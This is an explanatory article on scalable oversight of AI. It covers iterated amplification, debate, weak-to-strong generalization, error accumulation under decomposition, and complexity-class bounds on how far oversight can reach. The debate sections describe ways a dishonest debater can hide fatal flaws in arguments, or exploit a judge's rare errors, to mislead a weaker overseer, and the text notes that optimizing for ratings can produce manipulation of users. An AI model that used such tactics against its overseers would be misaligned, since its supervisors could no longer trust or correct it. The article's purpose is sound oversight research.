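# Which tasks can be decomposed for scalable oversight, and how far results from narrow benchmarks carry over

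## What do decomposition and weak supervision offer when nobody can check an answer directly?

Scalable oversight methods aim to let a weaker overseer reliably supervise an AI system that is more capable at the task. The overseer is a person or, in many experiments, a smaller model standing in for a person, and the overseer's judgement is used to train the system or evaluate its work. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues defined the problem as how to make the best use of scarce human attention when training a model. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues focused instead on supervising systems that might outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites both definitions and argues that the volume of AI output will strain oversight first. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes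 75% or more of their new code. Output on that scale threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before any of it exceeds what experts can understand.

Researchers have proposed two broad approaches. Decomposition splits a hard task into parts that a person can check. Weak supervision trains a model on labels that are flawed, or that cover only easy cases, and relies on the model to generalize beyond them.

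### Where a training signal comes from

Training a machine-learning system requires a signal to adjust it towards, such as a label, a demonstration or a score. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from.

For some tasks, an algorithm can provide the training signal. A program can score a finished game of Go, or generate as many correct examples of a sorting procedure as training needs. The current form is the "verifiable reward", in which a program compares a maths answer with the known result or runs a code patch against its tests, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, because it tries its own approaches and training reinforces the ones that succeed. *Design the Feedback, Not just the Reward* (2026) credits such reliable checks with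 much of the progress that reinforcement learning (training by trial and graded outcome) has made in mathematics and programming. Open-ended requests have no single test of success, so researchers have turned to AI judges and written scoring guides for them.

For other tasks, people provide the training signal. They may label an image or steer a robot arm for the model to imitate, or they may only judge what the model does. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot doing a backflip. No person could operate the robot's controls, but anyone watching can tell a good backflip from a bad one. Companies train chat assistants largely on human ratings. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it works well as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad.

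Neither source is available for the remaining tasks, which Christiano and colleagues call "beyond human scale". Their examples are economic policy, frontier scientific research and the security of a large computer network. No single person can do these tasks, or understand enough of the situation to judge how well a machine is doing them.

Their worked example is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. A developer could train a model to imitate human planners' judgments, but those judgments may be far from the best available, and the model would copy their faults. Or the developer could train the model to predict how transit systems turn out in the long run, but each new data point would take ten years to arrive. The city will eventually find out whether it chose badly, but such results come too late and too rarely to train a model on.

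In that situation, developers tend to use a substitute that they can measure now. Christiano and colleagues warn that a substitute which tracks the real goal under light use can stop tracking it under heavy optimization, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. For example, user satisfaction is a fair guide to whether a service benefits society, but a system that maximizes it hard enough can also get high ratings by manipulating users.

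Answers can be hard to check because feedback is slow, or because the work is too difficult for a person to judge. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imagine an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user intended, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* traces the difficulty to the loss of ground truth, meaning independently known correct answers. Developers can fix a fault and try again as long as a person can read a transcript and see what went wrong, but not once the faults are too subtle for any reader to notice. According to the essay, developers had not really met this problem when it was written.

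Mathematics now offers a partial example of this problem. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 preprints, produced largely by an unreleased model. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the company withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, and it also revised 14 others. In the Australian Computer Society's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports a senior colleague's opinion that one paper was too unintelligible for a journal editor to consider. Yet work in mathematics is about as easy to check as work in any field. The sign error was found within a day, and OpenAI released many of the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each logical step, although mathematicians must still assess a verified proof's assumptions and significance.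 The difficulty here is that reviewers have limited time and the papers are hard to read. Burns and colleagues describe a harder case, in which no amount of reading would settle whether an answer is correct.

### Splitting the task: amplification and debate

Decomposition means splitting a question into subquestions and combining their answers into an answer to the original. Christiano and colleagues split the comparison of the transit designs into which is more useful, which costs less overall, and what could go wrong with each. These questions are still large, so they need splitting again. Usefulness divides into which routes and groups of riders each design serves badly, how much capacity it has at the bottlenecks, and how often delays will occur. Cost divides into construction, maintenance and disruption, and an analyst can estimate construction cost from comparable projects elsewhere.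 After enough splitting, some of the questions are small enough for a competent person to answer in an afternoon.

Someone then has to combine the answers, a step called recombination, which requires value judgements as well as arithmetic. They must decide how much a faster commute for one district is worth against a longer one for another, and what risks the city should accept. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this, and hope the model will learn these judgements along with the skill of combining answers, from the way a person does it.

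Iterated amplification turns decomposition into a training procedure. It starts with a human expert and an untrained model. The expert takes a question, puts a fixed number of subquestions to copies of the model, one at a time, and then writes an answer to the original question. The model is then trained to produce, on its own, the answers that the expert and the copies reached together. In the first rounds the copies return nonsense, so the model learns only the simple answers that the expert can in effect give alone. The expert can then use the model's simple answers to handle slightly harder questions, the model learns those too, and the process repeats. If all goes well, the final model's answers approximate those of an enormous team of copies of the expert. Training uses no outside score, because the goal is implicit in how the expert splits questions and combines answers. The finished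 model answers directly, without having to split the question, and may well have learned to treat the problem as a whole.

All this assumes that a person coordinating several copies of the model does better than a single copy. Christiano and colleagues point out that even if ten copies together perform only 10% better than one, the model still has something to learn from. The copies can also work one after another, and they don't have the rivalries that can arise in a human team.

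Debate uses the same kind of structure differently. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A weaker judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and both systems are trained to win. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge starts to favour Bali. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, and concedes. The judge sees only the line of argument that two strong opponents thought would decide the question, not a full survey of beaches, prices and weather. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has admitted that Bali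 is better than Alaska. After training, the systems' opening answers can be used without holding the debate.

Irving and colleagues' central claim about debate is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Whether debate yields true answers depends on this claim, which they treat as an empirical question to test in each setting. According to Christiano and colleagues, amplification and debate differ mainly in who answers the subquestions. In amplification, an independent copy of the model answers them, with no stake in the original question. In debate, one of the two contestants answers, having been rewarded in training for defending a position, and the protocol relies on the opponent to expose any bias.

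### Accepting a weak signal: generalization

The other response is to accept poor supervision and study how far a capable model will go beyond it. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a strong model, trained on the labels of a weaker supervisor, performs better than that supervisor. Burns and colleagues give a reason to expect this even though such training rewards the strong model for copying the supervisor's mistakes. A large model has already learned a great deal from its initial training on text, and a model that can write complicated code probably also has some internal grasp of whether that code follows the instructions. The supervisor then only needs to draw out the skill, and even labels with many errors might be enough to do that. Burns and colleagues study this by analogy, with a small model supervising a large one in place of a human supervising a superhuman system. They measure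 the outcome by the performance gap recovered, the share of the gap between the supervisor and a properly trained strong model that weak supervision closes.

In easy-to-hard generalization, developers train a model on easy examples that people can label reliably, and rely on it to carry the skill over to harder ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, motivate this approach by pointing out that labels for hard material are expensive and often wrong. On sufficiently specialized physics questions, they note, people who hold or are working towards a doctorate can err as much as 40% of the time, even though the questions have objective answers. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, propose training an evaluator on easy problems and using it to score a second model's attempts at hard ones, because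 judging a solution is often easier than producing one.

Sun and colleagues also distinguish easy-to-hard training from weak-to-strong training. In the transit case, weak-to-strong training would use planners' verdicts on whole systems, many of them mistaken. Easy-to-hard training would use only verdicts on something small, such as the timetable of a single bus route, where planners are rarely wrong.

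Burns and colleagues use "scalable oversight" only for methods that improve the supervision itself, and count generalization as a separate approach. A broader sense of the term covers both, since in each case a weaker party is trying to supervise a stronger one.

### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

Tasks also differ in how clearly success can be defined. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses alignment researcher Jan Leike's scale from crisp to fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, have clear success criteria that experts agree on, while fuzzy tasks lack them. Spotting a bus in a photograph is fuzzy because nobody can write down exactly what makes something look like a bus, but people do it almost without error, so their labels work well for training. Problems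 arise with what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their main example is working out what a body of research implies about whether an AI system is safe.

Systematic errors in labels matter more than random ones, which tend to cancel out over many examples. If reviewers keep missing the same kind of mistake, training on their approval teaches the model to make it, and the errors that remain are the ones people are worst at catching. Experts make systematic errors too. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, until the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to drop it. Physicists could correct their mistake because they could keep testing, but a developer who wrongly concludes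 that a dangerous model is safe may get no second attempt.

Even crisp tasks can be hard to check. The OpenAI preprints are in one of the crispest subjects, yet checking them will take a great deal of expert time. In Go, a strong move may baffle every human observer, although a program can count the final score instantly. Scalable oversight must eventually reach fuzzy tasks, which people judge badly. These tasks aren't necessarily hopeless, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt both decomposition and generalization from easier tasks as ways to handle them. Splitting a fuzzy task helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and some of the parts will be fuzzy too. Generalization from an easier task may well occur, but nobody can measure whether it did without a way to score the hard task.

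The evidence so far comes mostly from tasks whose answers can be checked. Christiano and colleagues first tried amplification on five algorithmic puzzles, with a hand-written program in place of the expert, and wrote that this did not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. Burns and colleagues used tasks with known answers because they could not have scored the results otherwise. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses a scalable oversight protocol in production. It is therefore still unclear which tasks have the structure that decomposition requires, and whether results from well-defined test tasks, for either decomposition or generalization, hold on work where nobody has the answers.

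## What makes a task algorithmically decomposable?

A task is algorithmically decomposable if a fixed, known procedure generates the subquestions and combines their answers. All five puzzles on which Christiano and colleagues tested amplification meet this definition, so a hand-written program could stand in for the human expert. Which tasks can be usefully split outside such puzzles remains an open question, according to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026). For the puzzles, the requirements can be listed, and one worked example illustrates most of them.

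### A worked example: powers of a permutation

A permutation σ sends each item in a set to an item in the same set, with no two items going to the same place. For example, a permutation of eight items might send 1 to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 8, 8 to 5, 5 to 3, 3 to 6, and 6 back to 1. The goal of the puzzle called permutation powering is to find where an item ends up after σ has been applied many times. For instance, σ¹³(1) is where item 1 ends up after thirteen applications.

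The procedure for splitting the question uses two identities:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Applying σ an even number of times is the same as applying it half that many times, then doing so again. An odd number of applications works the same way, with one more at the end.

Since 13 = 2 × 6 + 1, the solver applies σ⁶ twice and then σ once. Each σ⁶ is σ³ applied twice, and each σ³ takes three lookups. Starting from 1, three lookups go through 4 and 7 to 2, so σ³(1) = 2. Three more go from 2 through 8 and 5 to 3, so σ⁶(1) = 3. The solver then applies σ⁶ to 3. Three lookups go through 6 and 1 to 4, and three more go through 7 and 2 to 8, so σ⁶(3) = 8. The last lookup goes from 8 to 5, so σ¹³(1) = 5.

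### The conditions

The solver needed only the exponent 13 and the item 1 to choose those subquestions, not the full list of where σ sends each item. Christiano and colleagues call such a list the context. In a realistic case, the context might be a hundred-page design document, and the question might be which risks in implementing the design are largest. An overseer who can split that question after reading a few pages can supervise work on a document too long to read. Splitting the question doesn't help if the overseer has to understand the whole document to choose good subquestions.

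Each subquestion must also be easier than its parent. Halving the exponent guarantees this, because σ⁶ is closer to a lookup than σ¹³ is.

The splitting has to end in primitive questions that the overseer or a lookup can answer directly. Here the primitive question is "What is σ(x)?". OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a short public account of the same work, gives a less tidy example. An expert might split the defence of a computer network into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The splitting would end in questions that a person can answer, such as whether a particular line in a log file is suspicious.

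A known rule must then turn the subanswers into an answer. In permutation powering, the solver feeds the result of one subquestion into the next, which requires no judgement. The network example has no such rule, so someone would have to weigh the answers against each other, as with the transit designs.

The last condition is that, when a model has to learn the task, its training questions include every subquestion that splitting can produce. Every power above 3 eventually depends on σ² or σ³, so a model that never practises those two lacks the answers it needs for the higher powers. Drawing the training exponents evenly from 2 to 63 would give those two only about 3% of the questions. Christiano and colleagues therefore divided the exponents into five ranges (2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63) and gave each range an equal share of the questions.

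### How iterated amplification learns the task

Christiano and colleagues write H for the expert, X for the model in training, and Amplify^H(X) for the expert working with copies of X. They also train a second model, H′, to imitate how H splits questions and combines the answers. This is much easier to learn than solving the whole task, so H′ needs relatively few examples and can then do most of the expert's work.

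Training runs four processes side by side:

1. H and X answer a sample of questions together, and the system records every subquestion, subanswer and final answer.
2. H′ learns from these records to predict what H would ask and conclude.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers a much larger number of questions with X's help.
4. X learns to give the answers from step 3 directly, without any splitting. Researchers call this step distillation.

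All four have to keep running, because X's subanswers change as it improves and H′ must learn how H would respond to the new ones.

In permutation powering, H can compute σ² and σ³ from lookups alone, and X soon learns to copy those answers. H′ can then compute any power from 4 to 7 by calling X twice. X learns those powers too, and the range roughly doubles each time until it reaches 63.

Distillation is essential here because expanding the rule fully by hand takes thirteen lookups to find σ¹³(1), as many as applying σ thirteen times. Christiano and colleagues note that none of their five decompositions is efficient when run directly as a recursive program. In training, H′ splits each question only once. For σ¹³(1), it queries X for σ⁶ twice and looks up σ once, which is enough because X has already learned to answer questions about σ⁶ in a single step.

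### Five puzzles and their results

The table shows how the five puzzles meet the conditions. N is the puzzle size, which grew from 8 to 64 during training. The last column counts the queries made during training to the hand-written program that replaced H. The rules for union find and shortest path are simplified.

| Task | Context | Primitive questions | Decomposition rule | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
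| Permutation powering | A permutation σ of N elements | What is σ(x)? | Apply σᵏ twice to get σ²ᵏ; apply σ once more for an odd power | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | A function f of two numbers, and N definitions such as x := 7 or x := f(y, z) | What is the definition of x? What is f(a, b)? | Look up x; if it is f(y, z), evaluate y and z, then look up f | 6,000 |
| Union find | A forest (separate tree-shaped networks) with N vertices and one labelled vertex in each tree | What is a random neighbour of x? Are x and y connected? Does x have a label, and which? | Find a vertex y on the way from x to the labelled vertex, then ask for the label of y's tree | 20,000 |
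| Wildcard search | A function f on strings of six binary digits, non-zero for N of them | What is f(x)? | To sum f over a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*0, put 0 and then 1 in place of the first asterisk, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | A network of N vertices and 2N one-way links | What is a random neighbour of x? Is there a link from x to y? | Find the first vertex z on the path from x to y, ask for the distance from z to y, and add 1 | 24,000 |

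The full rule for shortest path breaks the condition that subquestions must be easier than their parent. To find the first vertex on the path from x to y, H asks X that same question. H then gets a second candidate, either by asking X again or by picking a random neighbour of x, and keeps the closer of the two. The subquestion is just as hard as the original, but X still improves because the better of two candidates tends to beat a single guess. The condition can therefore be relaxed to require only that X and H together do better than X alone.

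Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, in which the model trains on the true answers. Amplification learned all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown. OpenAI explains that the aim was to match supervised learning with less information, not to surpass it. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct examples, far more than a human expert could supply, whereas amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H. Amplification saved only the expert's time. X still trained on an enormous number of questions, with H′ supplying the answers, and each question took about twice as much computation.

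The same paper describes several limits of its experiments. Most importantly, hand-coded algorithms replaced the human, so the results cannot show whether people can split real tasks or whether a model could learn the messy splits that people would produce. The puzzles also have answers that a program can compute, unlike the tasks that amplification is meant for. X learned by copying finished answers, although Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important applications would instead train a reward model on the amplified system's judgements and have X maximize that reward. Finally, they could use their chosen questions directly, whereas the designer of a real system would start from the questions people care about and would have to make sure that training also covers the subquestions that arise when those are split.

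The paper also argues that real tasks will turn out to be decomposable. Its experiments show only that, given the right decomposition, a model can learn a task without being trained on correct answers to the larger questions.

### Errors multiply as the levels add up

In these experiments, every primitive question got a correct answer because the program looked it up. A person judging log lines will sometimes be wrong, and those mistakes affect every later answer that depends on them.

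Suppose that answers to the simplest questions are right 99% of the time, and that every other question needs two correct subanswers from the level below. Accuracy is then 98% one level up and 96% two levels up. After five levels, the final answer depends on 32 of the simplest answers, and 0.99³² is about 0.72, so more than a quarter of final answers are wrong. After ten levels, it depends on 1,024 of them, and the chance that all are right is about 1 in 30,000. This assumes that errors are independent, that any one of them makes the final answer wrong, and that nobody catches them. It also assumes, optimistically, that combining the subanswers adds no errors.

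Christiano and colleagues observed a mild form of this. The combined system was slightly less accurate at each depth than X was one level below, because it needed several correct answers from X at once. Their program caught some errors. In the shortest-path puzzle, for example, it checked whether the vertex X named was next to the starting point, and returned a question mark if it wasn't.

The losses were much larger when EleutherAI, a research group, used decomposition to have GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. At the shallowest nesting, writing out the steps raised accuracy from 15% to 66%. But accuracy with the steps written out dropped to 39% at the next depth and 17% at the one after. If each extra level had reduced accuracy by the same proportion as the first, it would have fallen to only about 44% and 29%. The individual steps were also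 harder in deeper expressions, and the share that GPT-3 got wrong rose from 34% to 80%.

In a second test, each function was defined in terms of several copies of another, so the number of subquestions multiplied at every level. Accuracy started at 22% and fell to 5.7% and then 0.9%. EleutherAI also tried multiple-choice word problems from the MathQA dataset. Worked solutions did not improve accuracy there, and GPT-3 scored close to the 20% expected from guessing. No single algorithm solves all of those problems, and the worked solutions skipped some of the reasoning, so the model had no fixed procedure to follow.

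*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model can also carry an early mistake through to the end when it works through a long problem in one continuous answer, without splitting it. A practical advantage of decomposing the task is that each step can be repeated and checked separately.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied this advantage to an extreme case, the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Leading reasoning models had solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but failed almost every time with more. Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, used a relatively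 small model, gpt-4.1-mini, and solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

MAKER calls the model separately for every move. Each call contains only the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, so the model's earlier reasoning cannot interfere with its output. The model returns one move and the resulting position.

Voting then corrects errors. The system asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer leads every other by a set number of votes, which was three in this experiment. Suppose the model is right with probability p, and all its wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. With a required lead of m votes, the correct answer wins with probability

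pᵐ / (pᵐ + (1 − p)ᵐ).

If the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong, a million-move run without voting would contain about a thousand errors. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the chance of error on each move to about one in a billion, and the whole run then succeeds about 99.9% of the time. Even if one move in ten went wrong, a lead of eight votes would be enough for a 95% chance of a perfect run. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need just a few more votes per step.

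This is practical only if the steps are tiny. If each call had to produce a long series of moves, two correct samples would have to match on every move, and the compute needed to reach agreement would grow exponentially with the length of the series.

The calculation treats errors as independent, and Meyerson and colleagues checked whether they were. In two trials on 10,000 sampled moves, the model got no move wrong both times. They also discarded any response that was too long or wrongly formatted, because such responses tended to mean the model had become confused. Discarding these responses mattered most on the few moves where the model kept making mistakes. One such move, number 10,241, took 18 votes to settle. In the wrong answers the paper reproduces, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one.

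*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical analysis, treats MAKER as an example of a general principle that splitting a task and cross-checking each part keeps errors from building up. It does not extend the result to debate in general, because debaters' messages can be persuasive and are sometimes confidently wrong.

### When the majority is wrong

Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, the same formula shows that requiring a lead of three votes lowers its accuracy to 23%.

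Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that this happens even on a puzzle of fewer than 200 moves. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers start on opposite sides of an empty cell and have to swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They gave the models the full strategy, as in the Hanoi experiment. With voting on every move, OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs at n = 11, 16% at n = 12, and none at n = 13, which takes 195 moves.

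The model handled most moves reliably, but from n = 12 it was wrong more than half the time on a few of them. Typically it miscounted when copying a long row of identical checkers and left one out, and taking more votes only confirmed the mistake. In the Towers of Hanoi, by contrast, o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 8% on every move for puzzles of up to 12 disks, so voting could correct its errors.

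Pushkin and Abbé's remedy partly reverses the extreme splitting. When the votes on a move disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one. The system discards any prediction that contradicts the moves already made and votes again using the rest. This raised the success rate at n = 13 from zero to 76%, but required nearly five times as much generated text. By looking further ahead, a model can detect that something has gone wrong, which it cannot do from one move in isolation. Different models also had difficulty with largely different moves, so combining several models might help.

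A vote among human reviewers would fail in the same way wherever they share a blind spot. In Checkers Jumping, a program can show that the majority is wrong, but the reviewers would have no such program.

### What the result owes to a known decomposition

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (finding a plan) from execution (carrying it out), and their experiment tests only execution. Every prompt contained the same strategy: if the last move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't move it. The researchers also decided in advance what counted as one step. Because they knew the correct move at every step, they could measure the model's error rate on a sample and calculate how large a lead an answer needed to win the vote before starting the full run.

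Voting also benefited from the puzzle's structure because each position had one correct move under the strategy, so correct answers matched exactly and the system could count them. Two sound assessments of a transit plan might have almost no sentences in common. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but that model might also make errors. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) similarly limits its analysis of stepwise reasoning, warning that open-ended writing, planning without intermediate checks, and tasks with no standard of correctness for each step may not have a suitable decomposition.

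In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had the model propose ways to divide large multiplication problems into two simpler problems and combine the results. Further calls to the model voted on the splits and the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Long multiplication is a favorable test because schools teach a standard way to split it and any answer is easy to check. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems have no decomposition into steps this simple, or have one that would take too much computation to find.

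## How large is the class of decomposable tasks in theory?

Someone had already worked out how to decompose the puzzles in the last section. Theorists have asked which problems oversight could handle if every question came with the best possible decomposition and every AI system played its part perfectly. They answer with a complexity class, which is the set of all problems that a given kind of machine can solve within given limits.

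### What a complexity class measures

The limits concern how the amount of computation grows with n, the length of the question. The class P contains the problems that some program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, too many for any computer to finish in practice.

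NP contains the problems for which a "yes" answer has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. For example, factoring a large number may be extremely hard, but anyone can multiply two proposed factors to check them. PSPACE limits memory instead of time. A program with a polynomial amount of memory can still run for an exponential number of steps, and PSPACE includes all of P and NP. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than P, though nobody has proved it.

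Irving and colleagues used complexity classes to measure the reach of debate. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program, put no limit on the debaters' computing power, and asked which questions the judge would get right if both debaters played perfectly. A judge working alone can answer questions in P. If one AI system proposes an answer with evidence the judge can check, the judge can answer questions in NP. Letting a second system reply adds another level of the polynomial hierarchy, because the first system's argument must now survive every possible reply. Each further turn adds a level, and if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches all of PSPACE.

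### One path through a million leaves

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can get that far. Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 1,048,576 (2²⁰). The correct answer is 82,025, but Alice claims 82,026.

Under the rules, Alice must say how many of her primes lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. The true figures are 43,390 and 38,635, so if hers add up to her wrong total, at least one of them must be wrong. Say she gives 43,391 for the lower half. Bob points to that figure, Alice has to split it the same way, and they repeat this until a single number remains after 20 halvings. If that number is 91, for example, Alice is now committed to it being prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, and Bob wins.

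The tree of possible debates has 1,048,576 leaves, one for each number in the range. The judge checked 20 sums and one leaf. For a range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, the judge would need to check 100 sums and one leaf, although the tree would have about 10³⁰ leaves. If Alice had told the truth, every path open to Bob would have ended in a true claim, so honesty is her best strategy.

The single path is good evidence only because Bob knew which half was wrong at each step. If Alice's count is wrong at just one number and Bob picks halves at random, he has about a one in a million chance of reaching that number.

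*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge can read even less. Alice writes out the result of every elementary step in a computation, Bob gives the location of one alleged error, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation with 1,048,576 steps, the judge reads at most 23 bits: 20 for the location, one for the disputed result and two for its inputs. The result doesn't enlarge the class of decomposable tasks, and it still assumes all-powerful debaters.

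### Amplification on the same scale

Iterated amplification depends on the factored cognition hypothesis, which holds that people can do complex thinking as many small, mostly independent tasks, each with limited context. The usual idealization of this is a tree called HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. Each round of amplification is meant to add one level to the tree that the model imitates, as researcher Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021).

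*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) compares several oversight proposals by the complexity class each can reach, assuming a polynomial-time human and optimal models. The table gives the main results, including a later improvement for amplification. All are lower bounds, so a proposal may reach a larger class.

| Proposal | Class reached | What the class contains |
|---|---|---|
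| Imitating a person | P | Problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Debate | PSPACE | Problems solvable with polynomial memory |
| Amplification with messages of readable length | PSPACE, later raised to EXP | EXP: problems solvable in exponential time |
| Market making | EXP | As above |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Problems whose "yes" answers have exponentially long proofs, checkable in exponential time |
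| Amplification or market making with pointers | R | Every yes-or-no problem that some program always settles eventually |

Market making, which Hubinger proposed in *AI safety via market making*, trains one model to predict what a person will conclude and a second to say whatever would move the person furthest from that prediction. In cross-examination, a debater can question a copy of the opponent that has not seen the later turns of the debate. Pointers, which are references to texts of any length, let the person work with a document without reading all of it.

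Hubinger's proof for amplification is also a formal model of factored cognition. The person reads a description of a computer's state partway through a calculation, carries out one step, and asks the model what the final result will be from there. If the model always answers as the person and the model together would, the answer is right however many steps remain. His follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, strengthened the result by choosing the subquestions more cleverly. These decompositions exist for any problem that comes with a program for solving it. There is no such program for evaluating the transit plans, and deciding which groups of riders a route serves badly is a very different task from carrying out one step of a calculation.

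A commenter on the comparison objected that nobody can build the models it describes, because physical machines cannot solve problems outside P. On this view, safety arguments that assume optimal models don't cover the models people will train. Another commenter replied that knowing what would happen at the optimum is still useful, and added that complexity classes describe how the resources a problem needs grow with its size, while people have fixed limits. For example, a person can solve a small logic puzzle of a type that becomes intractable at scale, but cannot multiply a trillion numbers, although that problem is in P. Irving and colleagues call their own results "analogies only". A lower row in the table is therefore a poor reason to prefer one proposal to another.

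### What the result assumes

Debate works only if the judge answers the final questions, the leaves of the tree, correctly. In the primes debate the last question is simple arithmetic, but a human judge would sometimes get it wrong. If the judge wrongly accepted one leaf in a thousand, a tree with a million leaves would contain about a thousand places where Alice could hide an error, and training would reward her for finding them. A low average error rate therefore gives little protection when a debater can choose the question. Debate also fails if the judge can't see the decisive evidence, as when two systems argue over a hidden coin flip.

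Both debaters have to play optimally. Bob needs the true counts to find the false half, and the best exact method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps for numbers up to 2ⁿ. That is about a thousand steps in the example above, but about 10³⁰ for numbers up to 2²⁰⁰. Neither debater could carry out that many steps, although the judge's part would still be easy.

Training also has to find the optimal play. Irving and colleagues hoped that self-play, which had produced superhuman Go programs, would settle near the equilibrium. But they also described how the systems could learn to be honest, forget how to answer dishonest arguments, and then start losing to them. The theorem doesn't establish which of these will happen.

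### Flaws that neither side can find

The assumption of optimal play caused problems when people tried the protocol. Barnes and Christiano (*Debate update*, 2020) report that human debaters defending a wrong answer could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known not to be prime but is extremely hard to factor. In a slightly tidied version of their example, the dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X, and none between X and the square root of RSA-2048. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which. A debater who could always tell would be able to factor the number by repeatedly halving the range. The honest debater can therefore only insist that there is a mistake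 somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that kind. They were more worried by ordinary physics questions, such as one about an iceberg. On these questions, the dishonest debater picks a related claim that has about an even chance of being true and would, if true, support the wrong answer. The debater then defends that claim the same way, and so on. After enough rounds the argument contains a false step, but the debater who built it doesn't know where, so questioning that debater won't reveal it.

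Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps and exactly one is false. Bob knows the conclusion is wrong, but each step looks 99.9% certain to him. A judge who checks 50 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding the false step, and would have to check 950 for a 95% chance.

The judge can't reject every argument that an opponent calls suspicious, because some correct arguments are also long and would fail if one step were wrong. A dishonest opponent can claim that such an argument contains an undiscovered flaw. Almost every step of a flawed argument of this kind holds up when checked, so the judge would have to check nearly all the steps to tell it from a correct one, which removes the advantage of debate.

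Barnes and Christiano conclude that, with debaters limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA. MA is roughly NP with a checker that may use random choices, and it is believed to be far smaller than PSPACE or NEXP, which unlimited debaters could reach. They expect the problem to limit amplification too.

They also describe an obstacle that more computing power wouldn't remove. An expert can be justifiably 90% confident in an answer because of long experience, yet be unable to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An AI system with concepts that people lack would be in the same position.

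### Writing out the whole argument

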